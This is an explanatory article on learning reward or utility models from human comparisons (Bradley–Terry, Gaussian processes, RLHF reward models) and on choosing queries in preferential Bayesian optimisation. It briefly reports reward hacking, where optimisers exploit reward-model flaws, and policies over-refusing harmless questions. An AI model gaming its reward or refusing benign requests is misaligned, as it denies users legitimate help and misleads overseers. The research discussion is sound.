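# Learning utility or reward models from human preferences and optimising solutions against them

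## What does it mean to learn preferences and optimise against them?

People can often say which of two things they prefer without being able to state the rule behind the choice. Preference-based optimisation is a family of methods in which a program collects such judgements, fits a numerical model to them, and then searches for designs, texts or behaviours that the model scores highly. Engineers use these methods to tune products when improving one quality worsens another. AI companies use them to train language models, where they are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both settings, the optimiser seeks a high score from the fitted model, which is only an estimate of what the person wants.

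### An engineer and two cars

An engineer designing the front of a car can vary the thickness of five structural members. Thicker members add mass and cost, and they can make the car either safer or more dangerous. *Multi-objective Bayesian Optimisation with Preferences over Objectives* (Abdolshah, Shilton and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the car is too soft, its front pushes into the passenger space, but if it is too rigid, the force of the impact injures the passenger. Given the mass, crash results and cost of two finished designs, the engineer can say which she would rather build. But she may well be unable to say how many extra kilograms she would accept for one centimetre less intrusion, or whether that rate would still hold for a car that is already heavy.

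Researchers use a version of this problem that leaves out cost as a standard test. *Locating the boundaries of Pareto fronts* (2018) describes its three outcomes as the car's mass, its deceleration in a full frontal crash, and how far the panel in front of the driver's feet moves inwards in an offset crash. Tanabe and Ishibuchi published the problem in *An Easy-to-use Real-world Multi-objective Optimization Problem Suite* (2020) with simple equations fitted to simulation data, so anyone can evaluate a design almost instantly. They caution that the fitted version differs from the original problem and that some may regard it as artificial.

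The engineer could write a formula that combines the outcomes into one number, but *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) points out that decision-makers often cannot do this. She could use a program to map every design that no other design beats on all counts at once (the Pareto front), but she probably cares about only a small part of that map and would have to run simulations for the rest too. Or she could compare designs two at a time and use a program to infer the trade-off from her answers.

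Comparing options also has an advantage over rating them numerically. Brochu and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* that rating scales differ between people, that one person's scale drifts over time, and that early examples influence all later ratings. Comparisons are quick too. In pilot studies at Meta, Lin and colleagues found that data scientists and engineers took 8 to 13 seconds on average to compare two sets of outcomes, and got about one comparison in ten wrong.

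### The parts of the problem

Every design the engineer might build is a **candidate solution**. The term covers anything a program can alter and a person can judge, including unfinished work. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to computer programs and sections of scientific papers.

Running a design *x* through the crash simulator gives a set of outcomes *f(x)*. The engineer's **utility function** *g* assigns each set of outcomes a number, which is higher for outcomes she prefers. The goal is to find the design that maximises *g(f(x))*. The simulator computes *f*, which takes time or money, but the engineer has never written down *g* and cannot read off its values. Sometimes there are no intermediate outcomes to measure, and the utility function applies directly to the solution. Manning's *The Nature of Preferences*,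 a textbook chapter on RLHF, gives the example of a reader who prefers one of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish.

The program does have a list of judgements, mostly choices of one option over another. It fits a **preference model** to them, which is an estimate of *g*. This usually involves assuming that the wider the gap in utility between two options, the more reliably the person picks the better one (the Bradley–Terry model is one formula for this). A preference model used to train an AI system or select its outputs is called a **reward model**, and it is usually a neural network. The **optimiser** is any procedure that then searches for solutions the model rates highly.

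The **learned score** is the number the preference model gives a solution. **True quality** is how good the solution is by the standard the model was meant to capture, which for the car is the engineer's own judgement. Over-optimisation means pushing the learned score so far that true quality levels off or falls. Many sources call this reward hacking.

For the car, over-optimisation might produce a very light design that scores highly on the learned model but that the engineer rejects as soon as she sees the crash results. Measuring the effect properly takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting them by using one large reward model, the **gold reward model**, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and treated its scores as the true quality.

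All of this assumes that *g* exists before anyone asks about it. Multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operations research, instead assumes that decision-makers form their preferences during the process. Dutta and colleagues draw on this tradition and let the utility function change over time. For example, an engineer who has never seen a car 100 kilograms lighter than her current one may not yet have a view on what that is worth. A fixed *g* is a convenient simplification that suits a week of car design better than a project whose goals are still changing.

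### Two uses of the model

**Guided revision** improves solutions to one problem in rounds, with the preference model steering each round. Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, split the work between two components, one that estimates the user's utility function and one that searches for the next solution to show. For the car, the loop runs as follows:

1. The simulator evaluates a first batch of designs, often chosen at random.
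2. The engineer compares pairs of results.
3. The program refits the preference model to all her answers so far.
4. An **acquisition function**, a rule that weighs the expected quality of an untried option against the model's uncertainty about it, picks the next designs to simulate. A similar rule can pick the next pair to show her.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until she is satisfied or the budget runs out.

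In the version by Lin and colleagues, the person then looks over the designs the program has tested and makes the final choice herself. The learned score can be used to sort the list for her.

**Direct optimisation** produces a system that can handle a whole class of problems. Such a system is a **policy**: it produces outputs with certain probabilities. Asked for a poem about a goldfish, a language model could write any of an enormous number of poems, some far likelier than others, and the policy is that whole spread of odds for every request it might receive. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard sequence, which for a language model comes to this:

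1. Developers start from a model that can already answer prompts, and keep a copy of it as the **reference policy**.
2. The model writes alternative answers to many prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to those comparisons.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers earn higher learned scores.

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert adds that the algorithm in the last step usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A simpler variant, **best-of-n** sampling, works without training the policy. It generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

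**KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence** measures how far the optimised policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies give the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as the optimised policy favours answers the reference policy would rarely give. It is measured here in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the optimised policy always gives the same one, the divergence is about 0.7 nats. If the reference policy gave that answer only one time in a hundred, the divergence would be about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n drifts surprisingly little by this measure. Gao and colleagues put its divergence at roughly 6 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

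The engineer ends up with one car, and for next year's model she runs the loop again, perhaps starting from some of her old comparisons. A trained policy can answer prompts written after the judges made their comparisons, so one round of judging can serve millions of later answers. Training also changes answers only indirectly, by changing the policy, whereas guided revision changes the design itself.

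The difference that matters most for over-optimisation is whether the expert keeps giving feedback during optimisation. The engineer sees each batch of results, so if the model gives a high score to a car she dislikes, her next comparison helps correct the mistake. A reward model that developers fit once and never update gets no such correction, however far the policy moves from the answers people judged.

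Many methods fall between the two. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy while people kept comparing clips of its latest behaviour, and reported that the new comparisons stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "online RLHF" for methods that collect new comparisons during training and "offline RLHF" for those that rely on an existing set.

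Guided revision can also work in a single sitting. When Lin and colleagues put all 75 questions to a simulated decision-maker in one sitting, their methods found designs about as good as with three sittings. A candidate solution can also be a policy. Schoenauer and colleagues searched over the 210 weights of a small neural network for balancing a simulated bicycle, and needed about 15 comparisons on average.

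### Where the methods come from

The idea that a number can stand for a preference comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), developed multi-attribute decision analysis into a working procedure. An analyst interviews the decision-maker, checks which attributes she values independently of the others, and builds a utility function from her answers. This procedure would suit the engineer's mass, safety and cost well, but the interview is demanding, with tasks such as giving exact trade-offs and choosing between hypothetical lotteries.

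Paired comparisons require less from people, and their mathematics came from psychology and statistics. Louis Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgement in 1927, and in 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most reward models still use. Chess ratings use the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Brochu and colleagues used such comparisons in a tool that helped people find the right look for a material in computer graphics, where the settings interact in ways that an artist cannot easily predict. At each step, the user saw two images and clicked the one closer to what she wanted. In a study with five people and 38 materials, users reached a target image in under nine clicks on average with the best of three rules for choosing the images. Schoenauer and colleagues credit this group with the first work, to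 their knowledge, on interactive optimisation of this kind.

Robotics researchers had a similar difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and somebody has to define that reward. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives the example of robot swarms, where an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour, but can rank the behaviours she sees. The same laboratory published *Programming by Feedback* two years later. Christiano and colleagues describe their 2017 method as the same basic approach, which they scaled up to neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of moving parts. Developers then applied reward models to language, for summaries, question answering and general assistance.

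Researchers have since brought language models back into the design loop. In *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the expert comments on results in ordinary sentences. A language model turns the comments into pairwise comparisons, and a conventional preference model learns from those and guides the search. The paper's test problems include the car.

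## How is a utility or reward model inferred from an expert's judgements?

To infer utilities from choices, a program must assume how a person's answers depend on their utility function. People choose less consistently when two options are close in utility, and most preference models use this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the options are. If the engineer always picked the design with the higher utility, each answer would reveal only the order of the two designs.

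### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is that the engineer perceives each design's utility with some random error and picks whichever design seems better at that moment. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show what follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with one long tail. The probability that she prefers design *a* to design *b* is then

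P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))

where *u* is her utility function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap in utility. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The Meta staff who got about one comparison in ten wrong were as reliable as the model would predict if every pair were 2.2 apart.

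If the errors have a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the formula becomes the **probit** model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal curve. The two curves are hard to tell apart once one is rescaled, so the choice between them depends mostly on which makes the mathematics easier.

Fitting the model means finding the utilities under which the engineer's actual answers were most probable. Each comparison contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to her answer, and the total is the log-likelihood:

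log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of ln P(winner over loser)

### Fitting three designs by hand

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a fitting method simple enough to do by hand. Each design has a positive strength, equal to e raised to its utility, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is *a*'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

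Suppose a team of engineers makes eleven comparisons among designs A, B and C. A beats B in two of three comparisons, B beats C in two of three, and A beats C in four of five, so A has six wins, B three and C two. Each design's strength starts at 1. Each round replaces it with the design's number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent's term in the sum is the number of comparisons between the two designs divided by their current strengths added together.

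- A: 6 ÷ (3/2 + 5/2) = 1.5
- B: 3 ÷ (3/2 + 3/2) = 1
- C: 2 ÷ (5/2 + 3/2) = 0.5

After one round, the strengths are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The next two rounds give 3.65 : 2.11 : 1 and 3.83 : 2.06 : 1, and the ratio settles at 4 : 2 : 1. Taking logarithms and setting C's utility to zero gives utilities of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The fitted model predicts that A beats C four times in five, which matches the observed rate.

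The log-likelihood rises from −7.62, when every pair is a coin toss, to −6.32 under the fitted utilities. This makes the team's answers only about 3.7 times as probable as they would be by chance, so eleven comparisons are weak evidence even when the fit looks perfect.

The method also fails if the expert's answers are too consistent. If A had won all eight of its comparisons, raising its estimated strength would always improve the fit, so the estimate would grow without limit. Hunter's condition for avoiding this is that, however the designs are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A careful expert's answers to a handful of questions will often violate this condition, so practical methods usually add a penalty or a prior that favours moderate utilities.

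### A weighted sum of known attributes

Utility has to depend on properties that designs share, because a separate number for each of the first three gives no way to score a fourth.

The simplest choice is a weighted sum. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, use one to configure computers and plan delivery-style routes, and fit the weights by Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood. For the car, let the attributes be mass saved, in hundreds of kilograms, and intrusion avoided, in centimetres, and let both weights start at 1. The engineer now chooses a car that is 50 kg heavier than the alternative but has 1 cm less intrusion:

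1. The chosen car minus the rejected one gives a difference of −0.5 in mass saved and +1 in intrusion avoided.
2. The current weights turn this into a utility gap of 0.5, so the model gave her choice a probability of 62%.
3. The program multiplies the difference by the remaining 38% and by a step size (here 1), and adds the result to the weights. They become 0.81 for mass and 1.38 for intrusion.

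If she had chosen the lighter car, which the model gave only a 38% chance, the step would have been larger and in the other direction. Earlier methods for such problems added the full difference after every answer, however predictable the answer was. Defresne and colleagues measure uncertainty by fitting several sets of weights from different random starting points and checking how much their scores differ.

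A weighted sum has few unknowns, so the expert needs to give only a few answers. With nine features, Schoenauer and colleagues needed two comparisons on average to get a simulated cart to balance a pole, though the expert was also simulated. A weighted sum makes the strong assumption that the engineer would trade kilograms for centimetres at the same rate in a light car and a heavy one. Somebody must also list the attributes in advance. If the engineer cares about the shape of the bonnet and nobody listed it, her answers will look noisy.

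The error rate a program assumes for the expert also affects learning. In a simulated grid world, Schoenauer and colleagues found that a program that underestimated the expert's competence learned more slowly and showed less relevant behaviours. The simulated expert then made more mistakes.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process drops the fixed rate of exchange and assumes only that similar designs have similar utilities. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, worked out the version for paired comparisons that LILO and many other tools use. It has five steps:

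1. **Prior.** Before any answers arrive, the utilities of all the designs have a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The correlation between two designs falls with the distance between them. In a typical setting it is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.
2. **Likelihood.** The probit model links utilities to answers. The chance of preferring *a* to *b* is the cumulative normal curve at (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) / (√2 σ), where σ is the typical size of the error in each perceived utility.
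3. **Best estimate.** The program finds the utilities that best balance agreement with the answers against plausibility under the prior. This is a convex problem, which means that a standard method cannot get stuck on a poor solution. The prior also stops the utilities from running off to infinity.
4. **Laplace approximation.** The full range of utilities consistent with the answers has no simple formula. The program replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the best estimate, and sets the width by how sharply the probability falls away from that peak.
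5. **Tuning.** The program sets σ, and the rate at which correlation falls with distance, to the values that make the whole set of answers most probable.

The result is an expected utility, with a margin of error, for any design, tested or not. A wider margin makes the model less confident about which of two designs is better. Suppose the expected gap in utility between them is 1, and judgement errors alone give the gap a variance of 1. The model then predicts the better design with 84% confidence. If uncertainty about the utilities themselves adds 3 to the variance, confidence drops to 69%.

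González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish uncertainty about an expert's answer from uncertainty in the model. If two designs are equally good, the engineer is equally likely to choose either, however often she is asked. More data can reduce the model's uncertainty about whether that probability is 50%, so this uncertainty is a better guide to where further questions will help than the uncertainty of her answer.

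Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets with 6 to 60 measurements per item. After training on 100 to 1,000 pairs, it put 12% to 18% of unseen pairs in the wrong order. They derived the preferences from recorded numbers such as house prices, so these figures include no human error. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so twice as many items take about eight times as long, but extra comparisons among the same items add almost no time. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the framework to people who cannot tell close options apart and to people with several conflicting utilities.

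### Neural reward models

Answers to prompts are texts rather than short lists of measurements, and the distance between two texts is hard to define, so developers build reward models from language models, which have already learned a lot about which texts are similar. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the learned score for a prompt and answer together.

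In an example of the training data from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt is a request for help replying to a professor about a late assignment. One answer is a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other is advice to say you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. People prefer the first. During training, the network scores both answers, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the human choice. The loss is 0.31 if the polite answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

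*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, which closely resembles the update for the engineer's two weights. The final layer is still a weighted sum, but training also shapes the attributes that go into it, so nobody has to list them.

That freedom requires far more data. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) used about 27,000 comparisons from a public dataset to train a language model to be helpful, and the model's helpfulness score fell when it was trained on only part of them. This method trains the language model without a separate reward model, but the figure gives a rough idea of how much data is needed. The comparisons usually come from many people, and a single score treats any disagreement among them as random error. A standard reward model also gives no margin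 of error for its score.

| | Weighted sum | Gaussian process | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical input | Attributes that somebody has listed | Up to a few dozen measurements | Text |
| Main assumption | Constant rates of exchange | Similar designs have similar utility | The network's sense of similarity carries over to new texts |
| Comparisons in the examples | 2 to 15, from simulated experts | 100 to 1,000 | About 27,000 |
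| Uncertainty | From several separate fits | Built in | None unless developers add it |

### Ratings, rankings and remarks

A plain comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an option, so an engineer who finds one car far better gives the same answer as one who barely prefers it. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) describes a model that lets people indicate the strength of their preference. The model learned faster from these graded answers than from plain choices, even under conditions that imitated human inconsistency.

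People may also see no difference between two designs. Defresne and colleagues then ask about another pair, but a model can learn from ties too. In one model Hunter describes, the judge declares a tie whenever the perceived gap between the designs falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.69, two equally good designs tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time.

The same mathematics applies to rankings if each ranking is treated as a series of choices, first of the best option overall and then of the best of those left. In the hand-worked example, A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has a probability of about 38%. Ranking five designs gives comparisons for ten pairs at once, but the judge has to keep all five in mind.

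Experts can rate one option at a time, but people are less consistent when rating options than when comparing them. *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) treats ratings as ordered categories. The model learns the cut-off points on the utility scale at which "poor" becomes "fair" and "fair" becomes "good", so the steps between categories can differ in size. Ratings can also show whether an option is acceptable, which comparisons cannot. An engineer who picks the better of two cars may still consider both unacceptable.

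A written remark can cover many pairs at once. Suppose the engineer writes that she would accept 50 kg more to bring intrusion under 10 cm, but no extra mass beyond that. This bears on nearly every pair of designs on her list. Kobalczyk and colleagues use a language model to make the conversion in LILO:

1. Before any results exist, the language model writes general questions about the expert's goals. Once results arrive, it can also ask her to rank particular designs, rate one, or explain how to improve it.
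2. The language model summarises her replies in terms as quantitative as possible.
3. It then receives two results at a time, along with all the results so far, her replies and the summary. It gives its reasoning and states which result she would prefer.
4. A pairwise Gaussian process learns from these labels and allows for some of them being wrong.

On three synthetic problems, the labels were 85% accurate in the first round and over 90% accurate later, though another language model simulated the expert. Pairwise labels also worked better than numerical scores from the language model. One weakness is that the Gaussian process treats labelling errors as independent. If the language model misinterprets the remark about 50 kg, it may get dozens of pairs wrong in the same direction, and each one will reduce the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

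Developers can also train a language model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from written profiles of people's taste in films. A large model arranged each profile from general to specific and wrote questions to reveal each part. The researchers then deleted the answers one by one, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They trained a smaller model to take a partial profile and ask the question that would restore the next missing piece. The trained model asks about genres before directors, and it recovered simulated users' profiles better than it had before training. It outputs a description in words, so an optimiser would still need a step like LILO's labelling to get a score from it.

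Remarks can help train reward models as well. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's written critiques of answers alongside their preference labels.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a utility scale. Adding 10 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward has no unique best fit until someone fixes the value of one reference option. For a reward model, the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better.

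This does no harm when the task is to pick the best of several cars, but it can matter for behaviour that unfolds over time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two rewards that differ only by a constant can predict identical choices but have different best policies if a task can end early or late. For example, a robot in a maze will hurry to the exit if its reward is −1 per step, but will stay inside for as long as possible if its reward is +1 per step. Both rewards predict the same choices when people compare clips of equal length.

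Bradley–Terry utilities are measured in units of the judge's error. If the engineer is tired and her errors double, every fitted gap halves, although she values the cars as before. A learned score therefore cannot be added directly to a cost in euros or to another person's score. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that the scale can change without changing any comparison score. It also shows that known margins of preference in fixed units can determine the scale, provided the comparisons are linked in the right way.

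A judge who never erred would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Her choices would show that A beats B and B beats C, but not whether B is closer in value to A or to C. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows formally that noisy comparisons carry information about the size of differences, while noiseless ones reveal only order. We infer how much better A is than B from how often people choose A, so the estimate depends on the assumed error model being right. Comparing sequences can relax this dependence. If rewards add up over time, a preference for two steps of one kind over three of another is evidence about the relative size of their rewards. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that, under one model of such choices, they determine the reward except for its zero point and scale.

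Suppose an engineer has compared steel cars with each other and aluminium cars with each other, but never a steel car with an aluminium one. Hunter notes that such data give no basis for rating one group against the other. Each kind of model fills this gap with its own assumption. A weighted sum applies the same trade-offs between attributes to every design, however extreme. A Gaussian process falls back to its prior average, with a wide margin of error. A neural reward model produces a score with no indication that comparisons are missing.

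### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs kept out of training, and report how often it gives the higher score to the option the judges preferred. Human error limits what this test can measure. If judges get one pair in ten wrong, even a perfect model will agree with them only about 90% of the time.

A more serious problem is that accuracy is an average over typical pairs, while an optimiser selects the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns it a huge, undeserved score. About 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling will produce at least one such answer 63% of the time, and will then pick one.

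Accuracy on test pairs can also mislead if the test answers differ a lot from those the reward model scores during training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that benchmarks use fixed collections of answers, while training applies the reward model to whatever the current policy writes. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives an example in which policies trained mainly for harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a separate reward model gave them negative ones. The two models did not conflict on a second dataset, whose prompts really were harmful. Refusing is correct on such prompts, so testing on them cannot show whether a reward model favours refusing only harmful requests or refusing everything.

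Accuracy also ignores the distance between scores. A model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them as well as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, but it provides much less guidance for training. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it barely separates the answers the policy is likely to give. In their bound, cutting the variance of the scores by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum training time ten times longer. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model spread the scores further apart. The same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so no single accuracy figure can rank reward models for every use. Poor separation makes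 training slow rather than dangerous, but it is another reason why the most accurate model may not be the best one to train on.

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as accuracy. A model is calibrated if, when it gives an option an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer that option about 80% of the time. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that high accuracy on familiar data does not guarantee a well-behaved policy. *EnGRICH* tested downstream behaviour more directly by training policies against four frozen reward models for 100 steps each, with the same prompts, starting policy and other settings. It then scored the policies with evaluators that had played no part in the training.

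## How does a search guided by the model choose its next candidates and questions?

A fitted Gaussian process gives every possible car an expected utility and a margin of error, but the engineer has time to compare only a few dozen pairs. The program must choose which cars to simulate and which results to show her. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, it bases each choice on a model of all her answers so far. González and colleagues named the method and called each comparison a duel.

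### The loop

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) describes a simple version of the design loop in which the engineer answers one question per round. The program first refits the model, scores possible pairs of designs with an acquisition function and picks the highest-scoring pair. The simulator then runs any design in the pair that it has not run before, and the engineer says which result she prefers. The loop repeats until the budget runs out.

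The budget is usually a fixed number of questions. Defresne and colleagues always ask 100, and suggest a stopping rule that adapts to the problem as future work. When the questions run out, *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) recommends the design with the highest expected utility, even if nobody has tested it. Uncertainty about a design can be a good reason to ask about it, since a bad design uses up only one comparison, but it is a reason for caution when deciding what to build, and some methods mark down uncertain designs at that point.

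A question can compare a new design with one already tried, instead of comparing two new designs. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe tested three options on synthetic functions: two new designs, one new design against the last one tried, and one new design against the best so far. With the same number of experiments, comparing against the best so far reached 0.87 on a normalised scale, while the other two reached 0.85 and 0.84. The differences are small compared with the variation between test problems, but comparing against the best so far also needs only one new experiment per question. The engineer needs a record of the best result to make the comparison.

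The same researchers let the user reject a design outright, which ordinary comparisons don't allow. When the user rejects a design as a "crash", the program adds artificial comparisons in which that design loses to every acceptable design so far. This steers the search away from similar designs. In the synthetic tests, the method cut crashes by up to 63%, and the final designs were slightly better on average.

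### Why the highest prediction is not enough

Suppose the model currently gives these estimates for three cars:

| Design | Expected utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Runner-up | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Outsider | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The simplest rule is to show the engineer the two designs with the highest expected utility. These are currently the favourite and the runner-up, and they will probably be the same two next time. Her answers improve the estimates for those two cars, but the outsider's estimate stays at 0.6 because nobody tests it. Yet if the three estimates are independent, the outsider has a 31% chance of being better than the favourite. Real searches often get stuck in this way because a Gaussian process gives an average score to designs unlike any tested so far, and a car that has won a few comparisons will score higher.

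The opposite rule, which González and colleagues call pure exploration, is to ask about whatever the model is least sure of. It never gets stuck, but it asks many questions about designs that are almost certainly bad.

Defresne and colleagues tested both extremes on simulated users choosing computer configurations. They measured regret, the percentage by which the final choice's utility fell short of the best possible utility. They also counted how many users saw no difference between the final choice and their ideal.

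| Rule for choosing questions | Regret | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility only | 2.7% | 60% |
| Uncertainty only | 8.0% | 45% |
| Both | 2.2% | 80% |

Choosing by expected utility alone worked fairly well here. One likely reason is that the model was a weighted sum, so each answer about one computer also changed the predictions for other computers that shared its parts. With a Gaussian process, an answer mostly changes the predictions for similar designs, so predictions can more easily stay poor for designs unlike those already asked about.

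### Expected improvement and Thompson sampling

**Expected improvement** is the average amount by which a design would beat the current best, counting any shortfall as zero:

expected improvement = E[max(0, *g(x)* − best so far)]

If we treat the favourite's utility as exactly 1.0, the runner-up has an expected improvement of 0.008 and the outsider 0.16, about 19 times as much. The outsider will probably turn out worse than the favourite, but the formula counts that as zero improvement rather than as a loss, and the outsider could turn out much better.

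In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the best value so far is a measured one. Comparisons do not measure utility, so preferential methods instead use the highest expected utility among the designs already shown. Brochu and colleagues pair the design that has this highest expected utility with the design that has the greatest expected improvement over it.

**Thompson sampling** instead draws one complete utility function at random from those that fit the engineer's answers, with likelier functions drawn more often, and picks the design that this function rates highest. It chooses the other design in the pair the same way, using a second, independent draw. If the favourite and the outsider were the only two cars, the outsider would be rated highest in 31% of draws. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, so the search moves from exploring to refining without manual adjustment.

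### The expected utility of the best option

Both of these rules started out in problems where the program can measure quality directly. Lin and colleagues derived one specifically for comparisons, called the **expected utility of the best option** (EUBO). For two options *y₁* and *y₂*, it is

EUBO = E[max(*g(y₁)*, *g(y₂)*)]

This is the average utility the engineer would get if she could take whichever of the two she really prefers. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) describes it as a widely used rule for choosing pairs.

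If the two utilities have independent normal distributions with means *μ₁* and *μ₂* and standard deviations *σ₁* and *σ₂*, there is an exact formula:

EUBO = *μ₂* + *d* Φ(*d*/*s*) + *s* φ(*d*/*s*)

Here *d* = *μ₁* − *μ₂* is the expected gap, and *s* = √(*σ₁*² + *σ₂*²) is the standard deviation of the gap. Φ is the cumulative normal curve and φ is the height of the bell curve. For the two pairs that include the favourite, the formula gives:

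- **Favourite and runner-up:** *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.141, so EUBO = 0.9 + 0.076 + 0.044 = 1.02.
- **Favourite and outsider:** *d* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.806, so EUBO = 0.6 + 0.276 + 0.284 = 1.16.

The program asks about the outsider, although the outsider's expected utility is well below the runner-up's. If the program asked nothing, it would recommend the favourite, which is worth 1.0 on average. Comparing the favourite with the runner-up adds 0.02 to that average, and comparing it with the outsider adds 0.16. The runner-up and the outsider have similar chances of being better than the favourite, at 24% and 31%. But when the runner-up is better, it is better by only 0.08 on average, compared with 0.52 for the outsider.

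Similar designs have correlated utilities, so *s*² falls by twice their covariance, which lowers the score of a pair of near-identical cars. To choose several questions at once, the program can score every pair with the formula and take the top few. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared this rule with others for LILO.

EUBO looks only at the two designs in the question, but an answer can also change the estimates for other designs. Lin and colleagues prove that this does not matter if the engineer makes no mistakes. In that case, a pair with the highest EUBO is also the question that most improves the program's final recommendation, out of all the designs available. The proof goes roughly like this:

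1. Take any question. After each of the two possible answers, the program would recommend some design.
2. Put those two recommended designs together as a new pair. The EUBO of this pair is at least as high as the expected utility of the recommendation after the original question, because the engineer gets the better of the two.
3. Asking about the new pair directly is worth at least its EUBO, because the program can always recommend the winner.
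4. So no question can be worth more than the pair with the highest EUBO.

Lin and colleagues show that if the engineer makes mistakes, the same pair still falls short of the best error-free question by at most 0.43 times the typical size of her errors. With errors of 0.1, the loss is at most 0.04. With errors of 0.4, the bound is 0.17, which is more than the whole value of asking about the outsider, so the guarantee is of little use.

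### Why expected improvement can stall

Expected improvement can also score a whole pair at once, by taking the average amount by which the better of the two beats the best so far. This seems close to EUBO, but Astudillo and colleagues found an important difference. Suppose there is a second outsider with the same estimates as the first, and the favourite's utility is known to be exactly 1.0:

| Pair | Expected improvement | EUBO |
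|---|---|---|
| Favourite and outsider | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Two outsiders | 0.29 | 1.05 |

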